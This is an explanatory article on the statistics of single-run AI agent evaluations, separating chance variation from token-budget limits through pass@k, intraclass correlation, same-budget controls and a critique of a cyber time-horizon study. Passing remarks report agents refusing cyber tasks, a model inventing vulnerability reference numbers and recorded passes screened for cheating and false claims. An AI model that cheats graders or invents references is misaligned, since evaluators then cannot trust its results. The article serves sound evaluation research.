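# Telling chance variation from budget limits in single-run agent evaluations

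## Runs, token budgets and pass@k

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or call other software. It works through a task step by step until it finishes or something stops it. Developers and safety institutes evaluate agents on sets of tasks with a checkable outcome, such as a bug to fix or a security flaw to exploit, and report the share that the agent passes. They usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the agent may use on each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, observe that most researchers also run the agent only once per task.

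Suppose an agent fails a task under a limit of 2 million tokens, then passes when the evaluator restarts it from the beginning with a limit of 10 million. The task may take more than 2 million tokens, in which case the first attempt had almost no chance. But agents rarely do the same thing twice, so this one may have been capable of passing within 2 million tokens and failed the first time by chance.

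If the agent failed at 2 million tokens because the budget was too small, the evaluator needs longer tries, and repeating the task at 2 million wastes money. If it failed by chance, more tries at 2 million would have produced the same success. An evaluator who confuses the two will either understate what the agent can do with a large budget or credit the budget with a gain that another try at 2 million might have produced.

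We call the first run's token limit the old cap and the re-run's limit the new cap. Chance variation means differences in outcome between runs of the same task under the same conditions. A budget-limited task has a near-zero probability of success under the old cap and a clearly higher one under the new cap.

### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt until the agent succeeds, gives up or is stopped. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and enforces limits. An evaluation therefore always measures the model and scaffold together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

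Bjarnason and colleagues describe the run as a loop. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a context containing everything that has happened so far. The model writes a response, which may contain reasoning, ordinary text and a request to use a tool. The environment returns a result, such as the output of a test, and the scaffold adds the response and the result to the context. When the loop ends, a grader checks the outcome. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote to the customer.

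Each step builds on all the earlier ones, so a tiny early difference can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues show this with two runs of Qwen3-32B on one task, adding a method to the Django web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, and their wording diverged at the 94th. One run went on to search a single file and made a patch in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The other searched a whole directory and passed. This happened even though the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, was set to zero. That setting should in theory make the output repeatable, but rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still make runs diverge.

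### What counts towards a token budget

A token budget, or cap, is the number of tokens after which the evaluation stops a run. Evaluators count tokens differently. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s evaluation software Inspect, describes a default that counts all the input the model reads, including text the provider has cached from earlier steps, and all the output it writes, including its reasoning. An evaluator can instead count only output, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. Two runs capped at two million tokens can therefore involve very different amounts of work, and comparing caps makes sense only if they use the same counting rule.

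Under the default rule, rereading earlier material uses most of the token budget. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. The agents used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mainly because the scaffold repeatedly fed the model the same material. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest category of tokens in every phase of the work.

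If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, and the model rereads the whole history at every step, it reads 5,000 tokens at step one, 10,000 at step two, and 5,000 × K(K + 1)/2 in total by step K, ignoring its own output, which is assumed to be small. It would reach a cap of 2 million tokens during step 28 and a cap of 10 million during step 63, so five times the tokens allow only about 2.2 times the steps. Scaffolds that summarise or drop older material (compaction) can fit more steps into the same budget.

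Token use is partly a matter of chance. Bai and colleagues found that total tokens differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, though the highest of four runs typically used about twice as many as the lowest. So a task has no fixed token requirement. One run may finish at 1.5 million tokens while another passes 2 million and hits the cap. A curve giving the probability of success by each level of token use is therefore a better description.

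### Why evaluators set caps, and how runs end

AISI recommends limits on agent runs because an agent may keep working with no realistic prospect of success, or wait on a command that never returns. Limits also keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, with a maximum below $60. At $10 a run, testing a single model on 100 tasks with ten runs each costs $10,000.

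A token cap does little harm if extra tokens would not have changed the result. For some years it was fair to assume they would not. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper by the research nonprofit METR, found that most models' success rates levelled off at token counts far below the limit. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, reports that the assumption began to fail for frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in November 2025.

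A run can end because the agent finishes or because it reaches a limit. In an Anthropic test of exploit-writing, each run lasted until the agent declared itself done or used up 3 million tokens. Evaluators also set limits on time, messages, model calls or money. When a run reaches one of these limits, Inspect stops it and scores the work so far, nearly always as incorrect. A run that ran out of budget (a cap-hit) therefore counts the same in the pass rate as one where the agent submitted a wrong answer.

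Other failures are unrelated to the length of the run. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs on 71 cybersecurity challenges. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, writing that the information provided was not enough to solve them. Bugs in the evaluation can also cause a run to fail. If an agent refuses at the first step, a bigger token budget won't help, but a second attempt might.

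### Success probability, pass@k and pass^k

The per-run success probability of a task, p, is the share of runs that would pass if the evaluator ran the task very many times under the same conditions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat each run as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "pass" with probability p. They stress that p measures difficulty for a particular agent and grader; another agent may have a quite different p on the same task.

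The conditions include the token cap. Anthropic argues that agents with different resource budgets and time limits are not taking the same test, and found a gap of 6 percentage points on one benchmark between its most and least generous computing set-ups. The probability of passing a task may therefore differ between the old cap and the new one. If the new pass is due to chance alone, the two probabilities are equal. If the task is budget-limited, the probability rises from near zero to something clearly higher. If it rises from, for example, 0.2 to 0.5, both chance and the budget contributed to the new pass.

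Three measures build on p, assuming that the runs are independent of each other:

- pass@1 = p, the probability that one run passes.
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs passes.
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k runs pass.

If an agent passes a task with probability p = 0.3, its pass@1 is 0.30. The probability that five runs all fail is 0.7^5 = 0.17, so pass@5, the probability of at least one pass, is 0.83. The probability that all five pass, pass^5, is 0.3^5 = 0.002. The agent's score on this task therefore ranges from 0.002 to 0.83 depending on the measure. Real results can differ nearly as much. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, in which the model Kimi-K3 reached a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%.

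For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute these measures for each task and then average them. Putting the average pass rate into the formula instead gives a different and often badly wrong answer. Suppose one task has p = 0 and another has p = 0.6. Their average pass@1 is 0.3, and putting that into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.83. The correct average is 0.49, because the agent never passes the first task however many times it tries. Pass rates in actual task sets have this kind of spread. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

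An evaluator who re-runs failed tasks and counts the new passes is also measuring pass@k. Suppose 100 tasks all have p = 0.3 and the token cap doesn't affect any of them. About 30 pass on the first run. The evaluator re-runs the other 70 with a larger budget and about 21 pass, which raises the score from 30% to 51%. The new score is pass@2, and the increase comes entirely from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

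### Estimating the probabilities from a few runs

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator who runs a task n times and counts c passes can estimate pass@1 as c/n. For larger k, the obvious method is to make k runs and see whether any passed, but the result swings widely from one set of runs to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that is now standard. They made more runs than k and computed

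pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no pass. With five runs, one pass and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of runs, and C(4, 2) = 6 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

Chen and colleagues show that putting c/n into the formula for pass@k instead gives a biased estimate, which here is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a task with p = 0.3, the true pass@2 is 0.51. Over many repetitions of a five-run experiment, this shortcut averages 0.468, while the estimator above averages exactly 0.51. The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, uses the matching estimator C(c, k)/C(n, k).

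With n = 1, the estimate of p can only be 0 or 1, and almost any true value could have produced either result. A task with p = 0.95 fails one run in twenty. Five failures in a row happen about one time in twenty when p is 0.45, as do twenty in a row when p is 0.14. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when no run passes, the usual formulas give an estimate of zero and a standard error of zero, which looks like certainty even though the true probability may be well above zero. Chen and colleagues print a programming problem for which their model had a p of 0.005. A hundred runs on such a problem would produce at least one pass about 39% of the time.

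A failure followed by a pass is not much more informative. If p is 0.3 under both caps, that sequence has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the task is impossible under the old cap and has p = 0.3 under the new one, the probability is 0.30, which favours the budget explanation by a factor of only 1.4. Even if the task were impossible under the old cap and certain to pass under the new one, the factor would be just 4 compared with a task that passes half the time under either cap.

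### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its fitted success rate crosses a set level, often 50%. To find it, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against those times.

The horizon depends on the token cap because the success rates do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and notes that this understates what the newest models can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports work by Lyptus Research in which the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million tokens to 10 million. An evaluator can attribute such a rise to the budget only if tasks get the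 same number of tries at both caps. Re-running only the failures at the higher cap would lengthen the horizon even if the extra tokens made no difference.

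## What happens when failed tasks are re-run at the same budget

Re-running an agent's failed tasks raises its score even at the same budget. The size of the increase depends on how much the agent's results vary by chance.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured chance variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym) and at two temperatures (zero and the setting the model's developers suggest). They ran each of these twelve set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

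The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 percentage points apart in the steadiest set-up and 6.0 points apart in the least steady. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9% at its usual temperature, but single runs over the benchmark scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change to the scaffold that had no effect could have measured a five-point improvement.

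Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation between runs. The widest range of scores, from 60.6% to 66.6%, came from Devstral-2 at temperature zero. Runs still diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Temperature zero also lowered that agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who uses it to eliminate chance variation may measure a weaker agent and still have the variation.

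Newer models also get mixed results when they repeat a task. Over the 20 runs per task in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 passed 44 of the 507 business tasks every time, failed 77 every time and had mixed results on the other 386. Its average pass rate was 46%, so a typical run over the whole set contains about 272 failures. About 195 of these, more than 70%, are on tasks that it passed at least once under the same conditions, and the other 77 are on tasks that it never passed. GPT-6 Astra is more consistent, with a pass@1 of 58% and a pass^20 of 47%, so most of its passes come from tasks that it hardly ever fails.

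Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, ran eleven frontier models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. The best model passed 69% of its runs, but it passed only 44% of the tasks all eight times.

### Steady scores and unsteady tasks

A benchmark score can stay the same while the results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes two runs of GPT-5 mini on 278 tasks. The score was 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, 24 from fail to pass and 24 from pass to fail. If the evaluator had re-run only the 132 failures, the same 24 new passes would have raised the score to 61.2%.

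The same thing happened with an early software agent that used GPT-4. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that six runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but that results on individual tasks could change considerably. The agent's pass@1 was 17.9% and its pass@2 was 23.9%, so a second try raised the solve rate by six points.

### Splitting the variation between tasks and runs

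Results in a table of repeated runs vary for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, and the agent doesn't always get the same result on the same task. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether a test gives repeatable results, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance).

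If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the ICC is 1 and re-running the failed tasks produces no new passes. If every task has the same success probability, the ICC is 0 and the failed tasks are no harder than the passed ones.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied this measure to agents that answer questions using web search, running each question 64 times. On GAIA, a set of questions that need reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. About 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results on the hardest level therefore came from differences between runs of the same question. More accurate agents weren't always more consistent. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an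 ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735.

Some of this variation may not come from the agents. The paper counted any answer that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong and used another model to grade the rest, so slow servers and inconsistent grading would also lower the ICC. Estimating the ICC from very few runs can also be misleading. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, the ICC was 0.428 with two runs per question but 0.304 with 64, so an evaluator with only two runs would have overestimated the agent's consistency.

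Chance also affects whether an agent finishes in time. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. They varied the model, the instructions and other settings, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent submitted an answer in some runs and ran out of time in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same combination. A single run that hits its time limit is therefore weak evidence that the task needs more time, because the next run may finish well within the same limit.

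### Why re-running failures raises the score

Suppose a task has a per-run success probability p, and the runs are independent. The agent fails the first run with probability 1 − p and passes the second with probability p, so the probability of a failure followed by a pass is p(1 − p). Write E for the average over all tasks in the benchmark. The first run fails an expected share E[1 − p] of the tasks, and a share E[p(1 − p)] fails and then passes. The expected share of failures that pass the second time is therefore

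E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].

The combined score is E[p] + E[p(1 − p)], which equals E[1 − (1 − p)²]. This is pass@2.

Take a benchmark of 100 tasks. The agent nearly always passes 40 of them (p = 0.9), passes 30 half the time (p = 0.5) and can't do the other 30 at all (p = 0). The average results are:

| Tasks | p | Pass first run | Fail first run | Failures that pass on re-run | Passes that fail on re-run |
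|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **51** | **49** | **11.1** | **11.1** |

The first run passes 51 tasks. Re-running the 49 failures adds 11.1 passes on average, raising the score to 62.1. A third try at the remaining failures would add another 4.1, and further tries would bring the score closer to 70, the number of tasks the agent can do at all.

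If the evaluator also re-ran the 51 tasks that passed, 11.1 of them would fail on average, cancelling the gains from re-running the failures. A full second run would therefore still average 51 passes. Re-running only the failures raises the total because the tasks that already passed have no chance to fail.

On the re-run, the agent passes about 23% of the tasks it failed, less than half its overall pass rate of 51%. The rate is lower because the failed tasks are harder on average, and 30 of the 49 are impossible for this agent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that failed tasks will pass at the benchmark's average rate.

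The ICC gives a shortcut. For results that are either pass or fail, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score. The within-task part is E[p(1 − p)], which therefore equals μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC). Dividing by the failure rate, 1 − μ, gives

share of failures that pass on a re-run = μ(1 − ICC).

In the example, μ is 0.51 and the ICC is 0.556, so the formula again gives 0.23. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two hypothetical evaluations in which an agent scores the same 73%, but the ICC is 0.66 in one and 0.30 in the other. By this formula, a re-run would pass about 25% of the failed tasks in the first and 51% in the second, raising the scores to roughly 80% and 87%.

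The gain from re-running failed tasks can also be estimated from the spread of scores across full runs. If each task's result is independent of the others, the variance of the number of tasks passed is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is a task's chance of passing. This sum is also the expected number of failures that a re-run would turn into passes. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks out of 500. Squaring 7.5 gives about 56 tasks, so an agent with this standard deviation can gain about 11 points from a second try at its failures.

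This second shortcut needs a good estimate of the spread, which takes many runs. The six scores in *SWE-agent* happened to be so close together that the shortcut would predict a gain of less than one point instead of six.

### What happened when researchers re-ran failures

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) re-ran an agent's failed attempts to fix 75 bugs from real Python projects. The agent made six separate attempts at each bug, with at most eight responses per attempt. With gpt-5.4-mini, it failed 181 of 449 valid attempts. They restarted each failed attempt once from the original code, with the same prompt and limits, and 54 (29.8%) passed. With the larger gpt-5.4, the agent failed 85 of 450 attempts, and 37 of those (43.5%) passed after a restart. When they repeated the restarts, 28% passed with gpt-5.4-mini and 48% with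 gpt-5.4.

The failures differed widely in how likely they were to pass on another try. Ye and colleagues also tested four kinds of restart in which gpt-5.4-mini received information about the failed attempt. Counting the plain restart, each of the 181 failures got five new tries. Seventeen passed all five, 63 passed none, and 101 had mixed results.

Re-runs recover much less when most tasks are beyond the agent. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems on 200 difficult web tasks, all with the same model at temperature zero. They collected 536 failures and gave each up to three fresh attempts, but only 6.9% passed. They also re-ran 54 of the successful runs three times each, and 85 of those 162 re-runs failed, which means many of the original passes on these hard tasks were lucky.

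Some of the new passes were lucky guesses. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. None of the attempts found the necessary weather records, but one restart answered 30% from general knowledge of the city's weather, and the grader accepted it.

The table below compares the effect of a single re-run across several agents. The figures for Ye and colleagues and *ComponentBench* come from actual second runs. Those for *SWE-agent* are calculated from its pass@2, and those for Mustahsan and colleagues from the ICC formula.

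| Source | Model and tasks | First score | Failures that pass on re-run | Score with re-run passes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| *SWE-agent* | GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 17.9% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| *ComponentBench* | GPT-5 mini, graphical interfaces | 52.5% | 18.2% | 61.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | gpt-5.4-mini, Python bugs | 59.7% | 29.8% | 71.7% |
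| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 14.1% | 67.6% |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 39.0% | 86.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | gpt-5.4, Python bugs | 81.1% | 43.5% | 89.3% |

Agents with higher scores tend to recover a larger share of their failures, as the formula μ(1 − ICC) predicts when the ICC stays about the same. GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA level is the exception, because its results there were unusually consistent. The gains, about 4 to 12 points, vary too much for an evaluator to use a figure from another benchmark.

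### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed over a century ago that tall parents' children are, on average, shorter than their parents, and short parents' children are taller. The effect appears whenever someone picks out extreme results that are partly due to chance and measures again. For instance, patients with very high blood pressure readings tend to have lower readings the next time, even without treatment.

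A single run can only score 0 or 1, so a failed run is an extreme result. In the 100-task example, the 49 failed tasks have an average success probability of 0.23, and the 51 passed tasks have an average of 0.78. On a second run, each group's score moves towards its average probability, so the failed tasks seem to improve and the passed tasks seem to get worse.

The same effect appears when benchmark designers select questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) filtered out questions that leading models could answer, but the models tested later still scored above zero. The paper attributes this to noise in the models' answers and warns that small changes close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

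In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks and sorted each score into pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed category between runs. They also checked 180 recorded passes on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, for signs of cheating, false claims, grading errors and unstable results. Only 42.2% passed all the checks, and instability was the main reason for rejection.

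### The same-budget control

Medical researchers use a control group to guard against regression to the mean. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008) warn in *Regression toward the mean* that without one, people are likely to mistake this regression for an effect of the treatment. When an evaluator re-runs failed tasks with more tokens, the larger budget is the treatment, and the matching control is to re-run the same tasks at the old budget and count how many pass.

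Suppose the evaluator in the 100-task example re-runs the 49 failures with five times the budget, and 20 pass. The score rises from 51 to 71, so the larger budget appears to add 20 points. In a control re-run at the original budget, about 11 of the 49 would pass, so the larger budget accounts for only about 9 of the 20 points. The control count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2 for a typical set of 49 failures from this benchmark, so a single control could easily give 8 or 14.

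Research on self-repair, in which an agent gets a second try along with information about its first, has the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, points out that these studies almost always compare self-repair with no second try at all. Verma gave three small coding models the same number of tries with and without feedback. Starting over without feedback did best for the two smaller models and tied for best for the largest.

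In the Python experiment by Ye and colleagues, gpt-5.4-mini fixed 39.2% of its failures when it received a record of its failed attempt. A plain restart, the control, fixed 29.8%, so a second try alone explains about three quarters of those repairs. Without the control, all of them would have been attributed to the record. The difference between the two conditions was 9.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 18.9.

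For a token budget, the control works only if the two sets of re-runs differ in nothing but the cap. Both should cover the same failed tasks, start from the beginning, and use the same model version, prompt, scaffold and tools. Neither should give the agent any information about its earlier failure. Both sets are also best run at about the same time, as Ye and colleagues did in their later comparisons, because a provider may change a hosted model or its servers from week to week.

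The control uses relatively few tokens. With an old cap of 2 million tokens and a new cap of 10 million, re-running 49 failures uses at most 98 million tokens at the old cap and 490 million at the new one. The control therefore adds no more than a fifth to the experiment's maximum token use.

Some re-runs need no control because they only replace a broken measurement. *Async-RBench* (2026) re-runs an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score. A run that uses up its budget counts as a valid result, and a low score is never a reason to re-run. The score remains a pass@1 because the new attempt replaces the old one and the evaluator never picks the best of several valid attempts.

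A same-budget control estimates how many of the new passes chance would have produced anyway, but it doesn't identify them. In the example, about 11 of the 20 new passes didn't need the larger budget, and the evaluator still has to find out which ones.

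## Re-running failures at a larger budget and sorting the passes by tokens used

The token count of each new pass gives a first indication of whether chance or the larger budget explains it. If the original cap was 2 million tokens and the new cap is 10 million, a re-run that succeeds after 1.4 million tokens used none of the extra budget. The original cap would have stopped a re-run that succeeds after 6 million. An evaluator can sort all the new passes this way without more runs, provided the logs record their token counts.

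### The procedure

1. On the first run at the old cap, log the running token count after every step and the reason the run ended: success, wrong answer, surrender, refusal, cap-hit or software fault.
2. List every failed task. Leave out only those where a documented fault in the evaluation made the result meaningless.
3. Re-run each listed task once from the beginning at the new cap, changing nothing else, as in a same-budget control.
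4. For each re-run that passes, record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded.
5. Sort the re-runs into passes within the old cap, passes beyond the old cap, and failures.

Step 2 includes all the failures, not just the cap-hits, where extra tokens seem most likely to matter. An agent that gave up after 800,000 tokens may persist the next time and pass at 3 million, or it may start with a better idea and pass at 1 million. Re-running only the cap-hits would miss both kinds of pass.

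The number of re-runs in step 3 must be fixed in advance and be the same for every task. An evaluator who keeps re-running the tasks that seem promising will collect more passes of both kinds.

Step 4 is easy when the agent submits a single answer, such as a "flag", a hidden string that proves it has broken into a system. Software repair is harder because the grader checks only the final state of the code. An agent might write a correct patch at 1.8 million tokens and then spend another 500,000 checking it. The run ends at 2.3 million, but it would have passed if the evaluator had stopped it at 2 million and graded the code. To resolve such cases, the evaluator can save a copy of the environment just before the run crosses the old cap and grade that copy afterwards.

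The re-runs must also count tokens by the same rule as the old cap, or some passes will be misclassified. Even then, a few passes will land close to the old cap. Late steps are large when the model rereads its whole history. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step, step 28 alone reads 140,000, so the class of a pass near 2 million tokens can depend on whether the scaffold checks the limit before or after a step.

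### What each result suggests

If the agent passes on the re-run without using more tokens than the old cap allowed, it can do the task within the original budget. Chance variation is then the natural explanation for the earlier failure, unless the larger cap made the agent work differently from the start.

A re-run that passes after using more tokens than the old cap allowed needed the larger budget. The task may be budget-limited, or the agent may often finish it within the old cap and have been slow this time.

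A second failure is harder to interpret. The agent may lack the ability, need still more tokens, or have been unlucky twice. Sometimes the log helps show which is more likely. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in the business logic of web applications, describes a run in which the model Kimi K2.6, given a larger budget, made 138 tool calls over 159 turns. It kept guessing at past vulnerabilities in the software, some with invented reference numbers, and never found the flaw. An even larger budget would probably not have helped.

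In the earlier example of 100 tasks, 20 failures passed with the larger budget, and a same-budget control would have produced about 11 passes. If the cap doesn't change how the agent works, about 11 of the 20 passes should, on average, have used no more tokens than the old cap, because both kinds of re-run operate under the same conditions up to that point. Sorting the passes by tokens used therefore gives the same estimate without a separate control. Running a control as well would test whether the cap does change how the agent works.

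### The Lyptus study

The earlier example, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, comes from a 2026 cyberattack study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. The study covered 291 tasks, from short terminal commands to attacks on known flaws in real software. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the estimates of how long the tasks take a person, according to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026).

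Lyptus used METR's method and, with a budget of 2 million tokens, found a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. With 10 million tokens, the horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex rose to 10.5 hours. The Decoder reports that the researchers took this jump as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress. In the study, horizons doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, and at that pace it would take about ten months to go from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

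An undated summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, attributes the higher figure to "re-running GPT-5.3 Codex failures at 10M tokens". If that description is accurate, the model kept its passes from the 2-million-token run and got a second try only at the tasks it had failed.

When an evaluator raises the cap from 2 million to 10 million tokens and restarts only the failed tasks, each of those tasks gets a second chance to pass within the first 2 million tokens, as well as 8 million more. The runs that passed would also have passed under the larger cap, so skipping them would be fine if each failed run continued from where the original cap stopped it.

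Re-running the failures can raise a time horizon substantially even if the larger budget has no effect. METR-style horizons come from an S-shaped (logistic) curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If a hypothetical agent has a horizon of 3.1 hours and its odds halve with each doubling, its odds of passing a task that takes a person t hours are 3.1/t. For 7.5-hour tasks, the odds are 0.41, a success rate of 29%. If all tasks of that length are equally hard for the agent, a second try at the failures raises the rate to 1 − 0.71² = 0.50. The horizon appears to go from 3.1 to 7.5 hours, although the agent is no better with 10 million tokens than with 2 million.

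The inflation is smaller when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because more of the failures are on tasks the agent can't do. If the ICC among tasks of equal length is 0.5, the same agent's horizon appears to rise to 5.0 hours. If the ICC is 1, so that the agent either always passes or always fails each task, the horizon stays at 3.1 hours. These figures are hypothetical and don't estimate the error in Lyptus's result. That error depends on how many of the new passes used more than 2 million tokens.

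A few chance passes on long tasks could change the horizon estimate a good deal in this case. According to the summary, the longest task in any of the seven benchmarks takes 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon is extrapolated from the fitted curve. With the hypothetical slope above, a 55% success rate on 6.8-hour tasks would give a horizon of 8.3 hours, and a 65% rate would give 12.6 hours.

UK AISI has a similar problem with its own cyber tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 pass nearly all the longest tasks even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

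### The success-by-tokens curve

The success-by-tokens curve, F(t), is the probability that a run has succeeded by the time it has used t tokens. Suppose an evaluator runs one task 100 times with a cap of 10 million tokens. Thirty runs succeed within 2 million tokens, another 30 succeed between 2 million and 10 million, and the remaining 40 fail. The estimate of F is then 0.3 at 2 million tokens and 0.6 at 10 million. The curve never falls, and it may stay below 1 however large the budget.

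One set of runs at a high cap is enough to estimate the curve at every lower cap. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate*, using money instead of tokens. They ran agents three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and stopped most models at $2.10 per run. They then reused these runs to estimate results at lower budgets, counting a challenge as solved only if the spending up to the solution was within the budget.

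Raising the budget from $0.80 to the full amount increased Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 55.6% to 74.4% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because most of its successes had cost less than $0.80. No task got an extra try at the higher budget, so none of these gains came from second tries.

The method can't extend a curve past the runs' budget cap. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed no gain above $0.80, but its Cybench runs had a $0.75 cap, so they couldn't have shown one.

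A pass rate measured at a single time limit can hide large differences in how agents' success grows with time. *ScienceIDE* (2026) plots success against time for fifteen agents on scientific tasks with a limit of one hour. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had passed 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained 2.0 points, while Qwen3.8 Max gained 30.2. A 20-minute cap would have shown a much larger gap between Astra and Qwen than a 60-minute cap.

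An agent that often runs out of tokens may still gain little from a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymous model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but its success rate barely rose in simulations of much larger budgets.

Using a longer run to estimate the result under a lower cap assumes that the agent would have acted the same way until it reached that cap. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the cost or token budget, which removes one reason for the agents to act differently under a lower cap. *ScienceIDE* states that its curves show when the one-hour runs finished, and that nobody re-ran the agents with shorter limits.

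Using the curve also means treating success as final. That suits tasks where the run ends when the agent finds the flag, but some agents can keep working and spoil a correct answer. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models maths problems to solve from scratch at four budgets, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, with four tries at each. Gemma-4 E4B's measured success rate fell from one budget to the next on 18 of 40 problems, and on five of these it fell by at least two of the four tries. Bulut interprets this as overthinking. Drops of a single try, like those on 8 of 42 problems for the other model, Ministral-3 3B, are easier to attribute to chance.

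### Bounds on the effect of the budget

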